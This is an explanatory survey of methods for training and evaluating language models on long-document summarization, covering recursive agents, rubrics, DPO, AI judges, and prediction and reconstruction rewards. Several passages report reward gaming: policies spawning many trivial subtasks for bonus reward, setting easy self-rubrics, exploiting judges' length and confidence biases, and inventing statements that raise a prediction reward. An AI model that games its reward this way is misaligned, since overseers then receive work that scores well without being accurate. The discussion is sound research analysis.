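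Merging's low score on motives may come from its weak account of events. In a separate test on all 126 novels, Yuan and colleagues removed one part of the profile at a time. Removing the events lowered accuracy from 57.8 to 48.5 percent, while removing any other single part lowered it by less than a point.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the method. Claude 3 Sonnet, reading in one pass, averaged 3.70, almost the same as GPT-4-Turbo with merging. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody had trained them to merge summaries as Wu and colleagues trained their policy. The results suggest that one pass works better than chunking with written instructions when a book fits comfortably in the context window.

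### Does the model use everything it reads?

A model may not make good use of a whole book even when the book fits in its context window. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, tested this on 16 recent novels averaging 101,000 tokens. They split each novel into 4,000-token passages and had GPT-4o list the facts in each passage at three levels, from its central point to fine details. GPT-4o then wrote questions about the passages. Six models received the whole novel with each question and answered with a short summary.

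The table shows the percentage of listed facts that appeared in the answers, from the weakest model to the strongest.

| Type of question | Central points | Supporting points | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot and events | 77–95 | 43–64 | 15–38 |
| Themes and meaning | 76–90 | 43–54 | 11–27 |

The low figures for details are partly expected, because a summary has to leave something out. But models also recalled fewer facts from passages between 20 and 80 percent of the way through the book, with a drop of up to 10 percentage points for details. Selective summarising does not explain this difference, because the questions were of the same kind throughout. A tree gives the middle of a book as many leaf tasks per page as the beginning, although the 2021 policy still gave early material too much space in its final summaries.

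These models are also from 2024, but newer ones have a related weakness. Sandlund gave GPT-5.4 two kinds of test at lengths from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. On RULER, which mostly involves finding or tracking particular items in a long text, it scored 95 percent at both the shortest and longest lengths. On OOLONG, where the model must classify many short records and count or compare the results, its score fell from 72 to 48 percent. There were only 30 OOLONG questions at each length, but the decline was fairly steady. Recognizing a theme that builds up through dozens of small scenes is closer to OOLONG, so a model that can find any sentence in a novel may still miss what the scenes have in common.

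For a famous book, a summary written from the full text can even be worse than one written from memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, the 2026 comparison of 25 classics mentioned earlier, tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both have context windows of a million tokens. For each book, each model wrote five summaries from the title and author alone. It wrote five more from the full text, with the title and author left out and an instruction to ignore prior knowledge. Both models then judged all 25 pairings of a summary from memory with one from the text. A book's score could range from −25, if the summary from the text won every time, to 25, if the summary from memory did.

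Reading did better on average for both models and both judges, and many books scored below −20. But when Gemini wrote the summaries, *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25. GPT-4.1's summaries of the same two works scored between −3 and −25, so the books alone don't explain Gemini's results. The researchers looked at some of the summaries and found that Gemini's account of *The Divine Comedy* was sometimes incomplete, although it had not reached its output limit. Gemini tended to summarise chapter by chapter, and the poem has many chapters.

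The judges only had to say which summary was more complete, so a summary written from memory could win with invented events. The instruction to ignore prior knowledge also could not stop a model from recognising *Hamlet*. The study is therefore better evidence of incomplete reading than of accurate memory. A program that calls the model on every passage at least guarantees that the model processes the whole book, even if later steps discard much of it.

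### The labeller still has not read the book

A longer context window doesn't make summaries easier for a labeller to judge. A model that summarises a novel in one call produces no intermediate summaries, so a labeller comparing two of its summaries must either read the novel or guess which is better. The guess would probably favour the more fluent summary, and reinforcement learning would then train the policy for fluency rather than accuracy.

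One solution is to let the model write in one pass and divide only the checking into parts. Deng and colleagues tested this with automatic judges, measuring how often each judge agreed with experts about whether sentences in the models' answers were true to the source.

| Judge | Text it received | Agreement with experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with an earlier method | Whole novel | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | The 4,000-token passage | 91.6 |
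| GPT-4o mini | The 4,000-token passage | 64.3 |
| Three crowd workers, by majority | The 4,000-token passage | 67.8 |

When GPT-4o had the whole novel, it was almost useless as a judge because its agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance. Giving it only the passage made it reliable and cut the cost of the evaluation from $10.50 to $0.53. Untrained crowd workers were still unreliable with the passage, which suggests that human judges need careful training, like that OpenAI gave its labellers, as well as a short text.

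Kim and colleagues found the opposite in FABLES, where GPT-4 Turbo checked claims better with the entire book than with selected passages. The results probably differ because Deng and colleagues wrote each question from a known passage, so the judge always received the right text, whereas many claims in FABLES depended on more than one passage. Dividing the checking therefore works best for local facts whose location is known, and ordinary book summaries don't give those locations.

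Even with page references, checking a summary might not be much faster than reading the book. The summaries in FABLES had about 24 claims each. At the reading speed of OpenAI's labellers, a 4,000-token passage takes about 17 minutes, so checking 24 claims, each in a different passage, would take nearly seven hours. Reading the whole 120,000-token book would take about eight. Using 600-token passages would reduce the work to an hour, but with so little context a reader could mistake an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal. Checking claims one by one also doesn't show what the summary left out.

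A labeller in the book project could judge the top task in minutes by reading the lower-level summaries. Decomposition still saves time in this way when people have to give the feedback.

### Letting the model choose how to divide the text

In the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, the model divides a long text itself by writing code that calls a model on the pieces. The model at the root, or top, of the tree initially sees only the text's length, its opening and instructions for reaching the rest. To count the questions about places in a long list, for example, it might write something like this:

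```
count = 0
for part in split(text, 100):
    count = count + ask_model("How many of these questions ask about a place?", part)
answer = count
```

Each call to `ask_model` is a subtask, and three lines of code can create a hundred of them. The results stay in the program's memory, and the root model sees only a shortened version of anything the program prints, so the model's context window does not fill up. If the system allows more levels, the model handling a subtask can write code and create its own subtasks.

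The results below are for GPT-5 at the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the subtasks. In the pairs test, the model must find all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

| Method | Counting over a list (131,000 tokens) | Finding pairs (32,000 tokens) | Research questions over 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | Too long |
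| Code, without subtasks | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Code, one level of subtasks | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 |
| Code, up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 |

GPT-5's context window could hold the second test's 32,000 tokens eight times over, but the model still found almost no pairs. So dividing a text can help even when the whole text fits. But for the research questions, most of the gain came from keeping the documents outside the context window and searching them with code. Subtasks added only three or four points, and OpenCode, a programming assistant that could search the same material in a file, scored 94.

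Models are only partly able to choose a good way to divide a task. GPT-5.2 solved 39 percent of a set of long reasoning problems on its own and 51 percent when it could write code and create subtasks. But the same setup lowered its score from 26 to 6 percent on the mathematics problems and from 40 to 11 percent on computer science. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to break the problems down, those scores rose to 32 and 46 percent, and the overall score rose to 66. Adding levels of subtasks can also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder's score on the counting test dropped from 48 to 26 percent when its subtasks could create their own subtasks. It often made syntax errors, and each additional level was another chance for one to spoil the result.

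Most of these results involve no training, and therefore no reward. The small model mentioned earlier learned by imitating selected runs of a much larger one. Zhang and colleagues also ran one reinforcement-learning experiment, with a program checking the answers. The model learned to find and reproduce passages in texts of 64,000 tokens, and the skill carried over to texts of a million tokens. Neither case used human judgments.

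### Sharing the reward across the tree

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) went further and used reinforcement learning on every level of a tree of subtasks that the model builds as it works. An agent, meaning a model that works in steps using tools, can call a function that starts a new copy of itself with a written goal. The copy starts with an empty context window, can start copies of its own, and returns its result. One policy runs every agent, as in the book project, but the number, size and content of the subtasks are not fixed in advance.

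The reward for an agent working on task X is

R(X) = s(X) + λ × (average of s over the subtasks that X created)

where s is between 0 and 1 and measures success at a task, and λ sets the size of a bonus for creating subtasks that succeed. If an agent solves its task, two of its three subtasks succeed and λ is 0.4, the reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. An agent without subtasks gets only s(X).

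The bonus uses the average because rewarding the number of successful subtasks taught the policy to create many easy, unnecessary ones. When Gandhi and colleagues tried this, training slowed, and the success rate collapsed after about 40 steps.

The method makes several attempts at the original task. To decide how strongly to reinforce an agent's actions, it takes the agent's reward and subtracts the average top-level reward from the other attempts. If that average is 0.5, an agent that succeeds at its subtask still gets +0.5 when the whole attempt fails. By contrast, *MemAgent*, described in the previous section, gives every step in an attempt the same credit.

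A tree usually has far more agents at the bottom than at the top, so the method gives every depth the same total weight. In the 224-task book tree, this would give the top task a weight of 56 and each leaf task a weight of 0.28. Wu and colleagues had much the same purpose when they chose a depth at random and then a task at that depth.

An experiment in a crafting game tested both features. To make an item, the agent first has to make its ingredients, which may need ingredients of their own.

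| Reward | Equal weight for each depth | No weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own success | 89% | 75% |
| Success of the whole attempt, shared by all | 79% | 61% |

Separate rewards clearly worked better here, which supports Wu and colleagues' choice. But the result may not carry over to summarization, because a program could check exactly whether an agent had crafted its ingredient, and any correct ingredient is useful to the parent, whereas a leaf summary can be accurate and still omit a fact that a later chapter needs.

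On the other two tests, only the original question had a known answer, so the reward also relied on GPT-5-mini to judge whether the subtasks had succeeded. The recursive agents scored an average of 0.32 on questions about long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, compared with 0.20 for a model trained to work alone. They answered 20 of 50 web research questions, compared with 12 for the single agent, but took about 18 times as long on the questions that both solved.

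The comparison on transcripts is weak evidence on whether a model that can read the whole text should split it. The single agent was trained with a window of 32,000 tokens on transcripts of at least 55,000, so it learned to search for keywords instead of reading. The crafting game is a fairer test because Gandhi and colleagues also trained both systems there with windows large enough for the training tasks. The recursive agents succeeded 96 percent of the time and the single agent 73 percent. On tasks harder than any in training, the recursive agents succeeded 88 percent of the time and the single agent 20 percent. Splitting the work evidently helped for reasons other than fitting the text into the window, at least in a game whose tasks divide cleanly.

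### Scoring a subtask that has no known answer

A judge that marks each subtask only as a success or failure gives a coarse signal, and judging every node in every tree takes a great many calls. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train the policy to do most of the judging itself. When an agent creates a subtask, it must also write a rubric, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. It writes the rubric before the subtask starts, so it cannot adjust the criteria to fit the result.

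Afterwards, another copy of the policy scores the work from 0 to 1 on each criterion. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, the subtask earns 0.65. If the copy finds that the agent did not complete the subtask at all, the subtask earns 0.

The obvious danger is that the policy sets itself easy criteria. If it were rewarded for high rubric scores, it could raise them without doing better work. Lyu and colleagues therefore train the writing of rubrics separately, using several attempts at the same subtask and an outside check on which of them succeeded. For each pair of a success and a failure, the loss is

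max(0, δ − score of the success + score of the failure)

where δ is the margin by which the success should win. With a margin of 0.2, a rubric that scores the success 0.7 and the failure 0.6 has a loss of 0.1. If it scores the failure 0.8, the loss rises to 0.3.

A third reward is for dividing the task. When the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's lowest-level subtasks that lie beneath it. This is a rough measure of usefulness, since an agent that passed its entire task to a single copy of itself would earn full credit without dividing anything.

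Lyu and colleagues compared their method with Recursive Agent Optimization on the crafting game and on a text-based world where agents have to coordinate. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | Crafting game | Text-based world |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| Rubrics, with no training in writing them | 72.3 | 51.1 |
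| Trained rubrics | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Trained rubrics and a reward for dividing the task | 74.3 | 65.1 |

Learning to write rubrics accounts for much of the improvement. In the crafting game, the trained policy's own rubrics worked better as a reward than the rubrics that Kimi, a much larger model, wrote and applied, which led to 73.1 percent. Rewarding the division of the task helped only in the text-based world, where it raised success on the hardest tasks from 5 to 23 percent but lowered it on medium ones from 93 to 85.

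A program did the outside check in the crafting game, and another language model did it in the text-based world. The system called that model about 36,000 times during training, compared with 148,000 for Recursive Agent Optimization. In both environments, a program checked the final result. The evidence comes from only one four-billion-parameter model in two artificial environments, so it is too early to say whether the method works on real documents.

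The outside check is the most interesting part for book summaries, because the loss requires only a judgement of which of two attempts at the same subtask was better. Labellers in the book project made these judgements when they compared summaries of a passage. In principle, their comparisons could train a policy to write criteria for its own leaf summaries. But the labellers couldn't tell which details would matter later in the book, so the criteria would have the same gap.

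### Models that delegate too much

Sandlund's experiments show how poorly models can divide a document without training or detailed instructions. He gave GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 one tool to read any stretch of a document and another to start a copy of themselves with a written request. The models used copies only occasionally. They sometimes tried to read a document longer than their limit, or passed the original question to a copy unchanged.

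Claude Opus 4.6 assigned different parts of the document to different copies of itself, but it created enormous trees of copies. A test of 100 questions cost more than $300, and the model counted too many items. Sandlund adds that it seems to do reasonably well with an unlimited budget, but he could not afford to confirm this.

He then trained a different and much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to imitate worked examples that other AI models had helped produce. From these, it learned to split a document in half repeatedly when order doesn't matter, and to pass a running record from one copy of itself to the next when it does. The examples also covered items that straddle a boundary, where a copy reads past the end of its range until the last item is complete.

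Each copy of the trained model could use only 8,000 tokens, while GPT-5.4 received the full document. The table shows their percentage scores on OOLONG.

| Length of document (tokens) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole document | 72 | 67 | 60 | 54 | 56 | 48 |
| Trained Qwen3.6, copies with 8,000 tokens | 61 | 54 | 54 | 56 | 46 | 47 |

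Sandlund describes the two as equally strong above 40,000 tokens. The small model is ahead only at 80,000, and with 30 questions at each length, the differences beyond that are too uncertain to rank the two. This is still a good result for a small model with such a short window. On RULER's long documents it did worse than GPT-5.4, scoring 86 percent against 95 at 320,000 tokens. Its weakest task was finding the most common words, where its score fell from 100 to 18 percent as documents grew. The copies reported only part of their counts, so words that were common overall but not in any one part were lost.

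This training used no reward. Sandlund also tried adding reinforcement learning, with a language model judging the subtasks as Gandhi and colleagues had done, but the results varied widely and the policy settled on simpler strategies that worked less well. He thinks reinforcement learning would need more computation and comparisons between several attempts at the same subtask, which Lyu and colleagues use when they train rubrics.

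### Planning an outline before writing

Decomposition can also help a model write a long text. A writer who plans an outline can decide how the sections fit together before writing them, whereas a summariser that works piece by piece has to find the connections afterwards. *OutlineForge* (Bao, He and Yang, 2026) treats writing a scientific survey as a series of 200 to 300 small edits, starting from an empty outline. The model can add, move, delete or rewrite parts of the outline, and the finished version then guides the text.

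Bao and colleagues made training examples by damaging published papers, for instance by deleting part of a paragraph, so that the model could learn the edits that repair them. After 200 edits, a fine-tuned model with 3.8 billion parameters scored 0.42 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.31 for SurveyForge, which writes its outline in one go. The fine-tuned model's score fell to 0.38 after 300 edits.

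The abstract describes reinforcement learning with rewards for correctness, coherence and accurate citation, but the paper defines no such reward and reports results only for fine-tuned and prompted models. Its "human preferences" are edits reconstructed from finished papers, and nobody compared two outlines. Outlines would be a natural thing to ask people to compare, since an expert can read one in a few minutes and object to its structure before the model starts writing the text.

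## How does it compare with other kinds of feedback?

Labellers in the book project compared whole summaries, one task at a time, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. A choice shows which summary is better, but not which sentence is wrong or whether the problem is a false statement or a missing event. Each choice also takes a few minutes of a trained person's time. Some alternatives collect more detail from people or use the same choices more simply, while others replace the people with a language model or an automatic test.

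### Marking the errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark the errors in a model's answers. (This is a different team from the book project's, although both papers have a first author named Wu.) The model received an ambiguous factual question with some background passages and wrote a short answer. Human-written answers to these questions average about 65 words. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds of error:

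- Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, scored for each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons.
- Facts that are wrong or that the passages do not support, scored for each sentence.
- Missing information, scored once for the whole answer.

They chose these units based on what annotators could agree on. When two annotators marked the same 300 answers, they often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false or unsupported fact.

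PPO then trained the policy with a reward that can arrive partway through an answer:

reward at token t = Σₖ wₖRₖ − β log[π(t) / π₀(t)]

Rₖ is the score from reward model k for a unit that ends at token t, or 0 if no unit ends there. wₖ is the weight for that kind of error. The last term is the KL penalty for a single token, where π(t) and π₀(t) are the probabilities that the policy and the original model assign to token t.

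The paper gives the example of a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer first says, wrongly, that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. Both sentences earn 0.3 for relevance. The first gets −0.5 for accuracy and the second 0.5, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness. If every weight is 1 and the penalty is left out, the policy receives −0.2 after the wrong sentence and 1.1 after the correct one, which includes the completeness score. An ordinary reward model might give the whole answer −0.35, which counts against both sentences.

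The same annotators also judged pairs of answers. Marking and correcting one answer took about six minutes per question, and so did comparing all six pairs of four answers. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. Annotators agreed more often about each kind of error than about which answer was better. Wu, Hu and colleagues report that training on the marked errors gave better results on all three kinds of error than training on preferences or demonstrations, in both human and automatic evaluations.

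The three reward models conflicted, which is unsurprising, since adding information can make an answer more complete but also gives it more chances to be wrong or irrelevant. Changing the weight given to each reward model changed how the policy wrote. A developer can therefore set the balance between accuracy and coverage explicitly, whereas a labeller comparing two summaries makes that trade-off without recording it.

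The question-answering test changed both the detail of the labels and the timing of the reward, while a second experiment changed only the timing. GPT-2 continued short prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and an existing automatic scorer rated the result from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). One policy received a single reward at the end, and another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. The per-sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant.

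The most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward at the end, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. The policy trained with sentence rewards also learned faster and wrote more fluently by an automatic measure. The continuations had at most 48 tokens, so the timing of rewards can matter even in text shorter than a leaf summary.

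### The book project's own trials

Wu and colleagues also had labellers highlight errors, but training a reward model on the highlights first did not improve it. This doesn't contradict the later result, because the book project's reward model still gave one score for the whole summary, and the policy got no signal about which sentence had lowered it. The tree narrows a fault down to one task, whose summary has at most 384 tokens. Separate rewards for each sentence would narrow it further, but the book project didn't test this.

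Their other trial used labellers' Likert ratings of each summary, on a scale from 1 to 7. They trained a reward model to minimise the squared error of its predicted ratings, so predicting 3.5 for a summary rated 5 gives a loss of 2.25. This reward model was about as accurate as the ones trained on comparisons.

Labellers would save little time by rating one summary instead of comparing two, because reading a leaf passage takes longer than comparing two summaries of it. Ratings can also be inconsistent, as Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 when labellers used the scale differently and their scores drifted. The book project may have partly avoided this because its labellers rated summaries while comparing them, so they had another summary as a reference for each rating. The paper reports no policy trained on the predicted ratings. Similar accuracy does not guarantee a similar policy, because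 the size of the scores affects training as well as their order.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Much of the machinery in the book project exists to turn comparisons into a reward and then train against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, uses a fact from the earlier discussion of the KL penalty: the policy with the highest possible reward multiplies the original model's probability for each output by e^(r/β), then rescales the results. Solving this for the reward gives

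r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π is the best policy for the reward r, π₀ is the original model, and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the input, so it is the same for two summaries of one passage and disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. The loss for training a reward model uses only that difference. Putting the new expression into it gives a loss for the policy itself:

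loss(π) = −E[log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])]

The labeller preferred y⁺ to y⁻. Training makes y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely, and the change is larger when the policy ranks y⁻ above y⁺. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's writing could degenerate without this weighting.

For the earlier pair of summaries, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference of 0.8 implied a 69 percent chance that a labeller prefers the first. With β at 0.05, a DPO policy predicts the same 69 percent only if the two log ratios differ by 16, which means shifting the odds between the summaries by a factor of about nine million. The best possible policy under the reward used with PPO would shift the odds by the same factor, since the two methods have the same ideal result and differ in how they approach it.

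Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO matched or improved on the summary quality of existing methods, including PPO, with models of up to six billion parameters. It was also much simpler to run, because it doesn't train a separate reward model or generate new summaries during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also lists simplicity and stability as DPO's advantages.

DPO would suit a tree of tasks in that every task already produces comparisons between summaries of the same input. But it learns only from pairs that somebody has judged. In the book project, the policy could train on 150,000 summaries that the reward model scored, and for composition tasks it trained on lower summaries it had just written. With DPO, it would learn composition from stored pairs based on lower summaries that an older model wrote. Whether this matters depends on how much the leaf summaries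 change between rounds of labelling, and the results on short texts don't answer that question.

### Judging each step or only the result

Outcome feedback scores only the final result of a task, while process feedback scores the steps that lead to it. For a book, outcome feedback would mean reading the novel and then comparing two final summaries. The book project used process feedback. Labellers judged individual tasks throughout the tree, and each task received its own reward.

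Feedback on individual tasks saves time when labellers judge a few tasks from each of many books, but not when they judge an entire tree. At the speeds Wu and colleagues measured, three comparisons for each of the 200 leaf tasks in the example book would take about 18 hours, and three for each of the 24 composition tasks another four to six. Reading a book took only about 12 hours, and judging every leaf includes reading the whole text. However, those 22 to 24 hours of labelling would also yield 672 comparisons from many points in the tree, whereas outcome feedback would yield a handful of verdicts that each depend on 224 steps.

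Even a leaf summary gets outcome feedback, because the reward model scores it only when it is complete. Scoring the text as it is being written would give earlier feedback, but *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) explains that a reward model trained only on finished texts scores fragments unreliably.

Zhang proposes dividing the score of the finished text among its parts using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each part's share is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a summary of two sentences scores 1.0, the first sentence alone scores 0.6, the second alone scores 0.2, and an empty summary scores 0. The first sentence adds 0.6 if it is added before the second and 0.8 if it is added after, so its share is the average, 0.7. The second sentence's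 share is 0.3. The standard calculation requires scores for incomplete texts, so it may not entirely avoid the problem with fragments. This is less of a problem with a tree, because each task produces a complete summary of the kind labellers have judged.

Feedback on steps did better in the experiments described so far. The sentence rewards reduced toxicity more than a single reward did, and Jeong and colleagues got better results when they rewarded each revision of a running summary as well as the final answers. But both experiments tied the step rewards to the final result. The sentence rewards added up to the score for the whole text, and Jeong and colleagues rewarded revisions partly for helping to answer the final questions. The book project rewarded a leaf summary only for how well it summarised a passage, which can conflict with producing a good final summary. These experiments therefore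 don't show that the book project judged its steps by the right standard.

### AI judges in place of labellers

An AI judge is a language model that reads the source and evaluates the outputs in place of a human labeller. Its choices can be used to train a reward model, or its scores can be used directly as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which people supplied only a written description of good behaviour, which a model used to generate the preference data.

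An AI judge could compare summaries of a book at every node of every tree. It could also read the whole book, but the GPT-4o judge that Deng and colleagues tested was far more reliable with a short passage. Splitting the text mainly saves time for a human judge, but it may make an AI judge more accurate.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, list many biases that researchers have found in AI judges. Judges favour answers because of their position, length, formatting or appeals to authority, with longer answers preferred, and they favour answers from their own family of models. They can prefer eloquent answers to more accurate ones. Unlike people, they also penalise expressions of uncertainty. This last bias would conflict with the book project's instruction to mark doubtful statements with remarks such as "[maybe]". A policy trained against such a judge might learn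 to omit these remarks, and guesses would then be treated as facts at the next level of the tree.

Tapwal and colleagues tested AI judges on a set of 1,000 summaries. Each judge compared a summary by a language model with one by an older program that copies sentences from the source. The text of the summaries stayed the same while the information shown with them changed:

- In the blind condition, the judge saw no labels.
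- In the truth condition, correct labels showed which kind of system had written each summary.
- In the flip condition, the labels were swapped.
- In the placebo condition, the summaries carried official-looking badges that said nothing about their quality.
- In the reveal-after condition, the judge saw the swapped labels and then the correct ones.

A reliable judge would give the same verdict and much the same explanation each time. Tapwal and colleagues found that false labels and meaningless badges substantially affected the judges, whose explanations also changed to fit the label. Signs of length and confidence changed verdicts even when the summaries were identical. Labels can affect people too. In the study of research-paper summaries described earlier, readers' guesses about who wrote a summary affected their ratings.

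For training, being swayed by length and confidence is a more serious weakness than being swayed by labels or badges. Developers can hide the labels, and a policy can't give itself a badge, but it can learn to write more and sound more certain. It would learn these habits quickly if they were rewarded, much as policies have exploited the length bias of reward models trained on human choices.

An older kind of automatic judge is a model trained to score summaries on fixed qualities. In *TIAO*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) used one called UniEval, which rates coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to summarise news. Their method also estimates which words in a summary depend on the article, by hiding half of the article's tokens and measuring how much the probability of each summary token changes. It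 then trains only on the 40 percent of summary tokens whose probabilities change most. These are likely to include names and numbers, but often not words like "the".

The average UniEval score rose from 0.879 before training to 0.922 with ordinary GRPO and 0.960 with the new method. But UniEval provided both the reward and the test scores, and the paper reports no human ratings. UniEval also gave OpenAI's GPT-5-nano 0.794, below the 0.872 of an untrained Qwen2.5 model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Either GPT-5-nano summarised news surprisingly badly in this test or the score misses something important. The gain from 0.922 to 0.960 is therefore good evidence that focusing on such tokens helps raise a given reward, but weak evidence that the summaries became better for readers.

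### Scoring with a rubric

Rubrics like those of Lyu and colleagues, described in the previous section, replace a general question about quality with a list of weighted criteria. The book project's labellers also worked from written criteria, but the reward used only their overall choice. A rubric keeps a separate score for each criterion, so a developer can see whether a rising reward comes from greater accuracy or smoother prose.

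A judge given a list of criteria can still settle on a favourite and then justify it. Tapwal and colleagues warn that a judge can use a rubric to defend a biased verdict more elaborately. They therefore tested a stricter procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each criterion, quoting the source, and cannot edit the notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only the notes, and the scores determine the ranking. The procedure made verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to labels than the other methods they tested.

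The procedure could be useful in a tree, where each task's source is short enough to quote from. But it would still check each summary only against its direct input, so the notes for a composition task could quote a false statement from a lower summary as evidence.

Rubric feedback also depends on the choice of criteria. The policy that Lyu and colleagues trained solved more tasks once it had learned to write better rubrics, but a rubric for one chapter of a novel could still miss a detail that becomes important only in a later chapter.

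### Rewarding a summary for what it helps predict

Jeong and colleagues avoid asking whether a summary is good and measure what someone could do with it. Before training the policy, they train another model, called the critic, on scientific papers and questions with known answers. The critic never writes anything during the policy's training. It only calculates how probable a given text is, and each revision of the running summary earns two scores:

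prediction = log q(answers | summary) − log q(answers | no summary)

consistency = log q(summary | earlier summary and new passage) − log q(summary | neither)

Here q is the critic's probability, and both scores are averages per token. If the critic assigns each token of the correct answers a probability of 0.6 with the summary and 0.3 without it, the prediction score is log 2, or 0.69. Subtracting the score without a summary keeps an uninformative summary from earning reward just because the questions are easy.

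If a policy were rewarded only for prediction, it could gain by adding plausible statements that point to the right answers, whether or not the text supports them. In a detective story, it could name the butler as the culprit before the book does and earn reward whenever the guess was right. The consistency score discourages this because an unsupported statement is no more probable given the passage than without it.

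Jeong and colleagues tested the consistency score by removing it while keeping the prediction score and the reward for final answers. Accuracy on the questions about papers fell from 66 to 52 percent, slightly below the 54 percent for a reward based on final answers alone. In the experiment with notes on conversations, the share of claims that contradicted the source rose from 4.3 to 6.5 percent. For summaries of the scientific papers, however, removing the score lowered the rate of contradictions from 1.1 to 0.6 percent, though supported claims also fell from 54 to 50. The consistency score helped the model answer questions, but its effect on truthfulness depended on the task.

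No person labelled the summaries, but the questions still had to be chosen, and here language models chose five per paper. For a novel, questions about events would reward a list of events, and a theme would count only if a question covered it.

### Rewarding a summary for what it helps reconstruct

*SUMONE*, by Zhang and colleagues, needs no questions. It splits the history of another model's work into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A nine-billion-parameter model, which does not change during training, tries to fill the gaps using the summary and the visible text. An AI judge then compares each reconstructed block with the original and gives two scores between 0 and 1. Recall is the share of the original content that was recovered, and precision is the share of the reconstruction that is correct. The reward is

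R = average of (recall + precision) − 0.1 × (length of summary / maximum length)

If recall averages 0.6, precision averages 0.8 and the summary uses half its allowed length, the reward is 1.4 − 0.05, or 1.35. Hiding half the blocks worked best. Hiding a quarter left too much information visible for the summary to matter, and hiding three quarters probably made the reconstruction too hard to give a clear signal.

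The reconstruction reward led to better results than an AI judge's direct opinion of each summary, but on the test about past conversations, the results varied by question type. Training on direct opinions raised the score on questions about updated facts from 0.24 to 0.71, compared with 0.43 for reconstruction. On questions that combined several conversations, it lowered the score from 0.51 to 0.14, compared with 0.41 for reconstruction. A composition task also requires combining information from separate texts, so a judge's general impression may also work poorly as a reward there, although these summaries were not of books.

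Jeong and colleagues make an argument that applies to reconstruction rewards in general. A false sentence added to a good summary need not make the original text harder to recover, so the reward may not penalise it. *SUMONE* has some protection, because a false sentence that causes errors in the reconstruction lowers precision. A false sentence that causes no such errors can still mislead a reader, but it lowers the reward only by adding length. Even a summary at the maximum length loses just 0.1 out of a possible 2.

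Reconstruction still needs an AI judge, but the judge's job is easier than giving a direct opinion. It only has to check the reconstruction against the original block, which serves as the right answer. This narrows the task, much as giving a labeller a short passage instead of a book does.

### The signals side by side

| Signal | Unit judged | Cost | Known failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
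| Comparisons on tree tasks | Two summaries of one task | About 1.8 minutes for a leaf task, including reading | Errors in the input count as true |
| Ratings from 1 to 7 | One summary | Nearly as much time, since reading takes longest | People use the scale differently, and scores can drift |
| Marked errors | Part of a sentence, a sentence or a whole answer | About 6 minutes for a short answer, including a correction | People disagree on where errors begin and end, and the rewards compete |
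| DPO | Two outputs for one input | The same comparisons, with no separate reward model | Learns only from pairs already judged |
| Outcome feedback | The final summary | Over 12 hours to read a book | Does not show which step caused an error |
| AI judge | Any output that fits in its context window | Computation, plus checks by people | Length, confidence and labels can sway it |
| Rubric | One criterion at a time | Writing the criteria and scoring each one | Misses what the criteria omit, and a judge can fit its scores to a favourite |
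| Prediction | One revision of a summary | A trained critic and questions with known answers | Can reward invented statements that point to the answers |
| Reconstruction | Hidden blocks of the source | One model to fill the gaps and another to judge the result | Treats trivial and important details alike, and may overlook added falsehoods |

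## How does it compare with other ways of helping people judge?

Labellers high in the tree had the lower-level summaries to help them judge. Other researchers have helped judges in different ways. In some experiments a model lists the flaws in an answer, and in others two models argue over which answer is right. A person can still make the final decision, unlike in schemes where an AI judge replaces people.

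### Judges who run out of time

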